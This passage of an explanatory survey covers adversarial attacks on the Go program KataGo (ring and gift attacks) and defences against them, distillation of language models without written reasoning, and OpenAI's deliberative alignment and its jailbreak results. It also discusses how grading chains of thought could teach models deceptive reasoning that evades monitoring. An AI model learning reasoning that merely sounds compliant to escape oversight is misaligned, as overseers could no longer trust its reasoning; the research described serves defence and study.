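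In the passing attack, the student makes an error that its teacher would have corrected, so the attack reveals a divergence between them. But in the ring attack, the teacher makes the error too, because it relies on the student to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. KataGo's training searches used at most about 1,500 simulations, and the ring attack wins 97.3% of games against a search with more than twice that many, so even a network that copied its teacher perfectly would have lost its rings.

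Whether an error counts as shared depends on which search is treated as the teacher. In eight of the ten positions above, the network made the same error as a search of 1,600 simulations but disagreed with a search of 500,000. Comparing a network with the search it was trained on can't reveal a shared error, because the two agree. The error can also survive repeated rounds of training. The policy head keeps copying a search that misses the danger, and the value head gets few game results that would correct it, since rings are rare when KataGo plays itself. Grupen and colleagues suspected that such value-head errors caused these defeats, and KataGo's overconfident estimates support that explanation.

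### Positions with one or two pointless stones

Lan and colleagues instead looked for mistakes by adding one or two stones to positions from real games and checking whether the program still played well. The added stones did not change who was winning or what the right move was.

The researchers used a KataGo search with 800 simulations to decide which stones were pointless and which moves were mistakes. The altered position might mislead this search too, so they also had it evaluate the best move from the original position. An attack on the program's moves succeeded if, in the altered position, the program chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. An attack on its evaluation succeeded if its estimate was wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which at least one attack on KataGo succeeded.

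| KataGo's simulations | Losing move, one added stone | Losing move, up to two | Wrong evaluation, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

(The paper's abstract says that KataGo with 50 simulations plays a losing move in 58% of games, but in the table of results that figure belongs to wrong evaluations.)

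These percentages are the share of games in which a program failed in at least one altered position, not the share of positions it failed in. Games had about 600,000 altered positions on average, so a program that failed in one out of 100,000 would still fail somewhere in almost every game if its errors were spread evenly. The table shows that very short searches did not protect KataGo, while 50 simulations helped a good deal.

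By design, the method mostly finds errors that a longer search would correct. If the 800-simulation search made the same mistake even with its hint, the researchers could not identify it. The errors they found are therefore more like those exploited by the passing attack than those exploited by the ring attack.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after more thought. They could identify every losing move as a mistake when the network had played without search, but only 70% when it had searched, so the errors that remained after search were subtler.

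Part of the weakness comes from the move history in the network's input. Lan and colleagues found that the network relies heavily on the most recent move, and the added stones replace the move it should be answering. Averaging the network's policy with its policy for the same position under a different move order lowered the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. Wang and colleagues point out that the altered history is also unrealistic, because it implies KataGo chose to play a pointless move. Lan and colleagues also had no way to steer a game into the positions they found, which the trained opponent does on its own.

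### Three defences and the opponents that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings. This can correct an error that the network and its search share, because the value head learns from how those games end. Copying more of the old search's moves would have repeated the mistake. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations, again by capturing rings.

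Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained at least one new opponent against each defended network. The last column compares the computation used to train each opponent, including the earlier opponents it was built from, with the computation used to train the network it attacked.

| Network attacked | Opponent's method | Network's simulations per move | Opponent's win rate | Relative computation |
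|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
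| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Training on known attacks.** The December 2023 network had trained on ring positions for a year and never lost to the original opponent, but it still lost to a new ring attack and to a "gift" attack that used no ring. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones. It then needs to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating a position forbids this, so a group of the opponent's that had looked dead survives. Giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without that rule. In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the new ring opponent's win rate at 4,096 simulations had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift opponent won none of 200 games at 512 simulations.

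Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which captured larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 simulations. Training it from an earlier opponent took 293 days of computation on a single graphics processor, or 0.7% of the amount used to train the KataGo network. In May 2024, the KataGo project began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test.

In the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the new KataGo. In each defence round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the opponent and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier opponents but lost most games to the ninth at 4,096 simulations.

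A separate opponent, which had not played any of the intermediate networks, also found a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations with about 5% of the network's computation, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made some attacks much less effective against a long search. It also seems to have weakened the network at ordinary Go, since the KataGo network it started from won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 simulations, a gap of about 115 Elo.

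KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on games against itself. It reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations. The original opponent, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 simulations. After further training, the opponent won 78% at 65,536 simulations.

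Convolutional networks are therefore unlikely to be the cause, though the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. This result is weak evidence about how little computation such an attack needs, because the opponent's training had used more than four times as much as the transformer's. Tseng and colleagues also cite a study in which a network combining the two designs handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

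The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to build rings that neither side can attack, so its training games rarely correct the weakness. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or on a much larger collection of attacks. The second option would require a way to find attacks with less computation, since finding them in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as the defence. The attacks would also need to be more varied. Every opponent in the nine rounds descended from the original one and attacked rings, while the gift attack came from a run that started from an earlier opponent that had not yet learned to attack them.

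## Language models trained to answer without written reasoning

In the board-game cases, the deliberation came from a search program built around the network. A language model can deliberate without such a program by writing out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so a model that answers at once does very little computation on the question. If it first writes 200 tokens of reasoning, it gets 200 more passes through the network, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote. The total computation grows with the length of the text, and Yang, Wu and colleagues note that recent reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens per question.

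Two studies from 2024 tried to train language models to answer without writing out their reasoning steps. The models are now old and weak, but the experiments are still useful because they compare the same task with and without the steps.

### Training on the answers alone

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, takes its terms from psychology. System 1 is the model answering directly, and System 2 is any method in which it writes intermediate text first. The teacher and the student are the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, so a difference in size can't explain any gap between them. The procedure needs questions but no correct answers:

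1. The model answers each question with a multi-step method.
2. The researchers discard the intermediate text and keep the final answer.
3. They keep an example only if the answer is consistent. Either most of several attempts agree, or the answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of two options.
4. They train the model to give the kept answer straight after the question.

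*Distilling System 2 into System 1* tests this kind of training on four methods. In *Rephrase and Respond*, the model rewrites the question in more detail before answering it. In *System 2 Attention*, it rewrites the question to remove biased or irrelevant material. *Branch-Solve-Merge* is for judging which of two responses is better. The model lists criteria, scores the responses on each one separately and averages the scores. The fourth method is ordinary chain of thought, tested on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

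| Method and task | Direct answer, before | Teacher | Direct answer, after | Tokens, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with biased wording | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, Open Assistant (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
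| Branch-Solve-Merge, MT-bench (agreement with people) | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 2,063 → 4 |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

In four of the six rows, the student beat its teacher. The filter probably explains much of this, since a majority vote over eight attempts is usually more reliable than one attempt. Without the filter, the last-letter student scored 87.5%. Some of the gain was also unrelated to deliberation. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own *direct* last-letter answers, filtered in the same way, its score rose from 30.0% to 69.5%. The same control left the coin-flip score at 54.5%, so the teacher's rephrasing did matter for that task.

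The judging results are the most impressive, because the student replaces about 2,000 tokens with four. It also changed its verdict less often when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. On MT-bench, it did so in 9.1% of cases, compared with 21.1% for the teacher and 80.9% for the original model. The researchers had trained it only on cases where the teacher's verdict stayed the same after the swap. Because the training questions all came from Open Assistant, the student also passed a mild test of off-distribution behaviour on MT-bench.

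On GSM8K, the distilled student did no better than the original model answering directly with eight solved examples in its prompt. Taking a vote over ten attempts raised the student's score only to 7.4%. The paper's brief explanation is that mathematics needs "a very different kind of reasoning" from the other tasks, and it leaves the question of when distillation works to future research.

Too little training data may be the main cause. There were 7,461 examples, each with its own arithmetic and only a final number to learn from. The tasks on which training succeeded could be learned as a single habit, such as ignoring a hint in the question or weighing the usual criteria, and a few thousand final answers may be enough for that. Errors in the training answers can't be the main cause, because about 57% of the answers were correct, and a student that reproduced its teacher's answers on new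 problems would have scored near 57%.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, kept the intermediate steps as training data and removed them slowly. They first trained a model to write out all its working. Then they deleted tokens from the beginning of the working and continued training, until only the question and the answer remained. With $k$ of the $m$ working tokens $z$ removed, the loss for a question $x$ with answer $y$ is

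$$-\log q(z_{k+1},\dots,z_m,\,y \mid x).$$

To multiply 12 × 34, the model writes numbers backwards, which makes carrying easier. Its full working is "8 4 + 0 6 3", for 48 + 360, and its answer is "8 0 4", for 408. After the first token is removed, the working starts at the 4, so the model has to handle the missing 8 internally. After all six are removed, it has to produce "8 0 4" immediately.

Training is sensitive to how the written reasoning is removed. The researchers removed eight tokens per pass through the data, and when they removed sixteen, training failed to converge on seven-digit numbers. They also had to reset the optimiser's running statistics after each removal, and to delete a few extra tokens in 2% of cases to make the change between stages less abrupt. Removing tokens from the end of the reasoning worked much worse than removing them from the start. The researchers suspect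 that the network absorbs early steps more easily because it can spread that work over all the positions of the question.

With GPT-2 Small, a model of 117 million parameters, the method worked very well on multiplication:

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

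The written steps for a nine-digit problem take up 246 tokens, and dropping them made the model 11 times faster. The second row is close to what Yu and colleagues did on GSM8K, since the model is trained only on questions and answers. Both rows without written steps use the same network, so it was able to multiply without them but didn't learn how from the final answers alone.

For multiplication of two 11-digit numbers, the method could not remove all the written steps. A model that kept some of them was over 70% accurate and ran four times as fast as one that wrote out every step. This may not be the network's limit. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps, using specially prepared training data that mixed short and long numbers.

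Each multiplication dataset contained numbers of only one length, and the researchers report no test on numbers longer than those in training. The 99% figure therefore shows that the remaining gap is small at nine digits, but not whether the model learned a method that extends to ten. Written long multiplication gives a model a procedure it can apply to longer numbers. However, GPT-4, which had no special training on this task, solved 77% of four-digit problems with written steps and none of the nine-digit ones.

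GSM8K again proved harder:

| Model | Answers only | Steps removed gradually | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Gradually removing the written steps preserves about 60 to 67% of their benefit in the two small models, 43% in Mistral and 7% in Phi-3. So a model that reasons better in writing doesn't necessarily keep more of that ability once the written steps are removed.

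The "answers only" column also suggests that the failure in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* may not be a hard limit. Trained on answers alone, Mistral reached 38% while the Llama model, which is ten times larger, reached 7%. Mistral had about 378,000 training problems, roughly fifty times as many as Llama. The base models also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to data.

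### Which tasks kept their accuracy

The length of the written reasoning doesn't predict which tasks models can still do accurately without it. GSM8K solutions in this dataset have a median length of about 20 tokens, less than a tenth of the working for nine-digit multiplication, yet every model lost accuracy on them. Variety in the steps is a likelier explanation. Multiplication uses the same steps in the same order every time, so the network can devote particular layers to particular steps, whereas a word problem requires the model to work out which steps are needed before carrying any out.

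In these two studies, models could do without written steps when clarifying a question, disregarding a misleading hint, comparing two responses against familiar criteria, or running one fixed calculation at a fixed size. They still needed written steps for word problems and the longest multiplications. The coin-flip result is hard to classify. The student nearly matched its teacher, but the teacher was wrong almost a quarter of the time, so the student could have matched it without keeping track of the coin.

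Work from 2025 and 2026 is mostly consistent with this division. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025) compares models trained to prefer deliberate answers with models trained to prefer quick ones. The deliberate models did better on arithmetic and symbolic problems, and the quick models did better on common sense, where they also gave more definite answers. Accuracy changed steadily as the blend shifted from one type to the other. Written reasoning therefore does not always improve a model's answers.

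*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* gives a theoretical reason why gradually removing the written steps during training can work. In a parity problem, the model must determine whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. The number of examples needed to learn this can grow exponentially with the size of the problem if the model sees only answers, but polynomially if it sees the steps. The paper proves that gradual removal keeps this advantage, which fits the multiplication results, where the steps mattered mainly during training. The proof covers how much data the model needs to learn, but not its accuracy on longer problems.

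Other methods replace written reasoning with hidden steps, in which the model computes with internal vectors. Training can collapse as the number of these steps grows. *SIM-CoT* (2025) addresses this by supervising each hidden step separately instead of supervising only the final answer. As in multiplication, the student benefits from seeing the intermediate results. The model still deliberates, but people can no longer read its reasoning, which Deng and colleagues also list as a limitation of their own method.

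Some written steps can't be removed. A model that answers questions by searching the web has to write its queries, and what it reads next depends on them. A student can also keep all its reasoning but lose something else, such as the text of the rules it reasons about. OpenAI's o-series models, described in the next section, are an example. In these cases the student has to learn to write good reasoning itself, and compounding error becomes a problem again.

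### Scoring the student's own writing

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's remedy to text. The student writes a response $y$ to a question $x$, and the teacher, without writing anything, gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point. In the most common version, training minimises

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \text{ written by } q,$$

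where $q$ is the student, $p$ the teacher and $y_{<t}$ everything before token $t$. With the student first, this is called the *reverse* KL divergence.

In practice, a program can use only the tokens that the student wrote. Each token $a$ gets a score of $\log p(a) - \log q(a)$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability and $q$ is the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is 1.1. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, averaged over fresh samples, these adjustments reduce the reverse KL divergence at each point and stop only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

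The student gets corrections in the situations it creates, including those that follow its own errors. These corrections are weaker than DAgger's because the teacher only rates what the student tried instead of supplying the right action, so a good continuation that the student almost never writes will rarely receive a score.

### Stale scores in multi-turn search

Running a large teacher on new text throughout training takes a lot of computation. An offline variant called Lightning OPD avoids this by having the student write all its responses at the start, storing the teacher's probability for each token, and training on this fixed record. Earlier work found that it performed about as well as the ordinary method on mathematics and programming, with as little as a quarter of the computation.

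Sun and colleagues tried it on questions that require several rounds of searching. Their 4-billion-parameter student started from behavioural cloning on the teacher's own searches. They ran the experiment with each of two teachers, one trained for search and one general model. The table gives the F1 score averaged over five benchmarks. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

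| | Search-trained teacher | General teacher | Training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58.4 | 54.7 | – |
| Student after cloning | 47.8 | 45.2 | – |
| After on-policy distillation | 49.6 | 48.4 | 168 / 146 |
| After the offline variant | 44.5 | 42.1 | 17 / 14 |
| After the repaired offline variant | 50.5 | 49.5 | 17 / 14 |

The offline variant left the student worse than it started on every benchmark, with both teachers. It also increased the KL divergence between student and teacher, by 0.18 and 0.46, while ordinary on-policy distillation reduced it. The student ended up spreading its probabilities more evenly over the possible next tokens.

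This may be because a stored score constrains only one token. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the teacher gives them 0.50, 0.02 and 0.48, and the record contains only the first token. Training should lower that token from 0.80 to 0.50, but the record doesn't show how to divide the other 0.30 between the other two. One way to reach 0.50 is to flatten the student's whole distribution, which gives about 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. The loss on the recorded token is then zero, but the second token's probability has nearly doubled, although the teacher gives it only 0.02, and the reverse KL divergence has risen from 0.57 to 0.61. With fresh samples, the student would soon produce the second token and receive a strongly negative score for it.

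This kind of flattening can occur when the teacher assigns a lower probability to a recorded token than the student did, which happened more often in search. The general teacher's probability was below about two thirds of the student's for 27% of tokens in search and 13% in mathematics. Sun and colleagues say their proof shows only that the training can produce flattening. It doesn't establish that this happened in practice, or that flattening lowered the scores.

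Their repair, DistOPD, records both models' probabilities for all the likely tokens at selected points and groups the rest together. The target is a blend of the teacher's and the original student's probabilities, and the training loss is the KL divergence with the target as its first argument. In the example above, the record would now show that most of the 0.30 belongs to the third token. On average, DistOPD slightly outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation with about a tenth of the computation. Scores rose after the repair, which supports the diagnosis, but the blended target is a second change that could have helped by itself.

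The repaired student still scores below its teachers, and the gap is larger on unfamiliar material. With the general teacher, the gap averages 2.5 points on the two benchmarks whose training questions the student was trained on, and 7.0 on the other three. FRAMES, with a gap of 11.5 points, accounts for much of that difference, and it may simply be harder for a small model.

### A model as its own teacher

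A model can also learn from a copy of itself, if the copy has information the model lacks. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model attempt each question five times. If one attempt succeeded, they showed it to a copy of the model and used the copy's probabilities to score the other attempts.

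The copy that was shown the solution usually answered better, so the teacher wasn't too weak. But the student didn't learn from it, and the share of questions it answered correctly stayed near zero for most of the training. Its searches looked varied but followed stock templates that had little to do with the question, a failure the researchers call *decoding collapse*. The collapse reinforced itself because a question on which every attempt failed provided no solution to show the teacher, so the student had fewer useful examples to learn from as it got worse.

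Yang, Meng and Wen attribute the collapse to inconsistent teaching, because the teacher changes whenever the student does and its guidance depends on which solution it is given. To reduce the first problem, they made the teacher's weights a moving average of the student's, combining 95% of the old average with 5% of the student's current weights at each step. Half of any change in the student then reaches the teacher after about 14 steps. This stopped the collapse, and the average share of exactly correct answers over seven benchmarks rose from 11.4% for the untrained model to 20.6%. Plain reinforcement learning on correct answers, starting from the same model, reached 34.8%.

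The second problem resembles that of the Mario controller, whose teacher could see the game's internal state. A teacher that has read a solution can act as if it had already found the evidence, while the student still has to look for it. In another experiment, a separate 7-billion-parameter teacher gave steadier results early in training. Showing this teacher successful attempts made its student worse, which is consistent with this explanation.

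On-policy distillation can still be useful in search. In *OPDSearch+*, Ye, Gu and colleagues (2026) distilled a general 14-billion-parameter model, with no special training in search, into a 3-billion-parameter student, then trained the student further with reinforcement learning. On the same seven benchmarks, the final student answered 44.0% of questions exactly, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier system of its size. They argue that distillation prepares the student for reinforcement learning by widening the range of behaviour that reinforcement learning can select from.

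Ye and colleagues put the teacher first in the KL divergence and report that reverse-KL versions were less stable. However, the version they describe uses a substitute for the reverse KL divergence that responds much more strongly to disagreement, because its correction grows with $q/p$, the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, instead of the logarithm of that ratio. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.005, the correction has a weight of 99, where the ordinary score would be −4.6. The substitute could account for some of the instability, especially as ordinary on-policy distillation improved the average F1 with both teachers in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

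### Shortening the reasoning instead

A compromise is to let the student keep reasoning, but in fewer words. Yang, Wu and colleagues had a larger model shorten a small model's solutions, then trained the small model to match the larger one's probabilities for each token of the shortened text. They chose a larger model because such models are often briefer already. On the same mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B used about 23% fewer tokens than Qwen3-1.7B. In a check on 100 problems, the teacher's versions were 93% shorter than the originals but close in meaning, scoring 0.81 on a standard measure of similarity, against 0.17 for solutions to unrelated problems.

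The student's own reasoning shrank by at most 27.1%, much less than its training texts did. The training target may partly explain this. The teacher's prompt includes the instruction to be brief when the teacher rewrites a solution, but not when it supplies the probabilities that the student has to match. The student is therefore trained to imitate the teacher's normal writing, which is only moderately shorter than the student's own.

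Accuracy held up on mathematics and improved on tests of code and long documents that were not part of the training. The measure is lenient because it counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts is correct. If a model's success rate on every problem fell from 80% to 70%, its score on four independent attempts would fall only from 99.8% to 99.2%. A loss of reliability on easy problems like those in GSM8K could therefore go unnoticed, even though it would affect users who ask only once.

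## Deliberative alignment in OpenAI's o-series models

Developers usually want a language model to follow written rules about which requests it should help with. If the rules are in the prompt, the model must read them before every answer, even when a user only wants a recipe. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series models to recall the rules from memory and reason about them in a chain of thought before answering.

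According to OpenAI's public summary of the work, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), ordinary safety training leaves a model to infer the underlying rules from many examples of good and bad answers, and OpenAI wanted to teach the rules directly. It used the method for o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for the later models o3 and o4-mini also mentions the method.

### The procedure

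The specification has a content policy for each category of sensitive request, such as violence, self-harm or illicit behaviour. Each policy defines its terms and specifies when the model should comply, refuse, or give a "safe completion". Safe completions are for cases where the model can't simply comply but a flat refusal might do harm. If a user writes about wanting to hurt themselves, for example, the model should offer support and point to professional help. Style guidelines set the form of each response. A refusal should contain only a brief apology and a brief statement that the model can't help.

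A detailed policy for one category takes up 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and all of them together would not fit in the model's input. For each training request, the researchers therefore put together a specification with full details for the relevant category and summaries of the others. A label on the request gives the category. Training then goes as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
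2. This model receives a request, the specification for its category, and instructions to cite the relevant passages and decide how to respond. It writes a chain of thought and an answer.
3. A judge, which is a reasoning model with the same specification in its prompt, scores each result several times. The researchers keep the results whose lowest score is high.
4. They delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model from step 1 on the requests, chains of thought and answers, along with other training data.
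5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers requests without the specification. The judge, which still has it, scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The first four steps applied to all the o-series models in the paper, while the judge's reward in step 5 was new in o1 and o3-mini.

Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the specification, $c$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the answer. The teacher is the model in step 2, which produces $c$ and $y$ with probability $p(c, y \mid x, s)$. Fine-tuning in step 4 minimises

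$$-\log q(c, y \mid x)$$

over the examples that passed the filter. This is behavioural cloning, and since the student starts as the same network as the teacher, all it lacks is $s$. (The student can also be a weaker model than the teacher, as in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026); the next section covers such cases.)

Guan and colleagues use the lowest score because a single run of the judge may overlook a problem. If one run misses a certain violation 40% of the time, four independent runs all miss it less than 3% of the time. Using the lowest score also rejects more good answers. If each run wrongly marks down a sound answer 10% of the time, four runs reject 34% of sound answers. This does little harm here, because the model can always write more.

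For some requests, the researchers also had a label for the ideal response, which came from a person or another AI and could be wrong. They presented the label to the judge as another AI's opinion and asked whether the judge agreed and why.

### One request from start to finish

If a user pastes in a newspaper article about a burglary and asks for a summary, the request falls under OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour. That policy allows the model to summarise a text that describes wrongdoing, but forbids advice that would help someone commit it.

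In step 2, the model reads the article, the request and the policy. It reasons in its chain of thought that the user supplied the text, that the policy allows summaries, and that the summary should not contain new instructions. Then it writes the summary.

Suppose the model makes two attempts and the judge scores each one out of 10 on three separate runs. The first attempt gets 9, 9 and 3. It gets the 3 because on the third run the judge detected that the summary explains how to defeat a lock that the article only mentions. The researchers discard this attempt because its lowest score is 3. They keep the second attempt, which gets 9, 8 and 9.

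In step 4, OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompt. The training example now consists of the article, the request, the chain of thought and the summary. The chain of thought still refers to a rule in the policy that allows summaries. To predict that reference reliably without seeing the rule, the network has to store the rule in its weights.

In step 5, the model might refuse a similar request. The judge, given the request, the refusal and the policy, would score the refusal low because the policy allows summaries. It would score a proper summary high, whether the model recalled the right rule or guessed.

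### Who sees the chain of thought

During filtering, the judge reads the chain of thought and rates its quality along with the answer. This makes sense because the student learns to imitate that reasoning, so an example that misstates a rule but reaches the right answer by luck would teach it the wrong rule.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers hide the chain of thought from the judge to avoid direct optimisation pressure on it, which could encourage deceptive reasoning. If the judge rewarded reasoning that sounds compliant, the model could learn to write it regardless of the answer that followed, and people could no longer rely on the reasoning to detect bad behaviour. The filter carries less of this risk because it selects once from finished texts, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model towards outputs the judge scores highly. Hiding the chain of thought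 doesn't remove all the pressure, since rewarding the answer also changes the weights that produce the reasoning.

OpenAI still recommends this separation. On September 28, 2026, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. Under the guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it.

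This is a recommendation to developers, and OpenAI has not always managed to follow it. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the independent AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that graders had access to the chains of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent models. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

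### What the training amortises

The teacher reads thousands of tokens of rules for every request. Training amortises only this reading, so the student works without the rules in its context but still writes out its reasoning each time. When Guan and colleagues let o1 use more computation for its chain of thought, it got better at resisting attempts to trick it and at following the complicated style rules for medical and legal advice, while its results on easier tests stayed about the same.

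The student also has to recognise from the request which policy applies, a task the teacher didn't have because the researchers used a label to choose which policy to show it. More training can help with this because, unlike the game state hidden from the Mario controller, OpenAI's rules are the same for every request, and the category usually follows from the request itself.

Rules trained into a model's weights can go out of date. OpenAI changed its guidelines for safe completions between o1-preview and o1. Judged by the new guidelines, o1-preview used the right style in 1% of its responses to self-harm prompts, and o1 did in 92%. A developer who keeps the rules in the prompt can change them by editing the text, though this works only if the model follows the new version.

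The student's knowledge of the rules may also be patchy. It trains on the passages the teacher cited for each request, never on the whole specification. If no training request calls for a particular rule, the student has little chance to learn it.

### Context distillation and Constitutional AI

Steps 2 and 4 are a form of *context distillation*, which Guan and colleagues credit to Askell and colleagues (2021) and to Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022). Developers add text to a model's prompt, record its answers, and then train the model on the same prompts and answers with the text removed, so that it behaves as if the text were still there. Deliberative alignment adds an instruction to cite the rules. Without that instruction, the recorded answers might follow the rules without mentioning them, and the model being trained would have only the answers to learn from.

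*Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, works roughly this way, as Guan and colleagues describe it. A model drafts a response, criticises the draft against a list of written principles (the "constitution"), and revises it. The developers then train the model on the request and the revised response, without the critique. For reinforcement learning, an AI with access to the constitution compares pairs of responses, and the developers use its preferences to train a second model that supplies the reward.

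Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both use an AI to produce or judge training data according to written rules. In Constitutional AI, the critique is the closest thing to a chain of thought, but the student never trains on it. The student learns the teacher's conclusions and answers without reasoning about the constitution. Deliberative alignment also trains the student to reproduce the reasoning, including the rules it cites.

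Guan and colleagues see another advantage in varying the specification between requests. Each example can include the full detail for its own category, so the student can learn more rules across the dataset than would fit in one prompt.

### How the models scored

The table compares three o-series models with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a chain of thought. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

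| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers to difficult real requests | 80 | 93 | 90 | 94 |
| Resists jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 37 | 66 | 88 | 75 |
| Uses the right style: refusals | 72 | 69 | 79 | 78 |
| Uses the right style: self-harm | 4 | 1 | 92 | 87 |
| Uses the right style: medical, legal and similar advice | 28 | 4 | 65 | 35 |
| Answers harmless questions that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 88 | 98 | 93 | 90 |
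| Translates or otherwise transforms text that the user supplied | 28 | 72 | 89 | 89 |
| Answers other requests that the policy allows | 69 | 87 | 84 | 83 |

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. StrongREJECT combines 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreak techniques. The score measures how safely the model responds to the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request, so it is much stricter than an average over all 35.

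The o-series models do better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Improving at both is more convincing than improving at only one, which a model could do by refusing everything or nothing. But GPT-4o differs from the o-series in many ways besides its safety training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from deliberative alignment.

GPT-4o and o1-preview score low on style mostly because neither was trained on the new guidelines for safe completions. The score for refusal style rose from 69% in o1-preview to 79% in o1, and Guan and colleagues suspect that the judge's reward in reinforcement learning was responsible. o1 still gets the style wrong about a third of the time when giving medical and legal advice. The guidelines for such advice are complicated, and there were fewer training examples than for self-harm.

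The automated grader sometimes misgraded responses to the jailbreaks, so 35 trained reviewers also graded the StrongREJECT responses of four models. They scored o1 at 92%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 90%, GPT-4o at 35% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 8%. With 60 requests, the difference between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about one request. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a model evidently doesn't need deliberative alignment to resist these attacks. However, o1 refused fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

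### Removing one stage at a time

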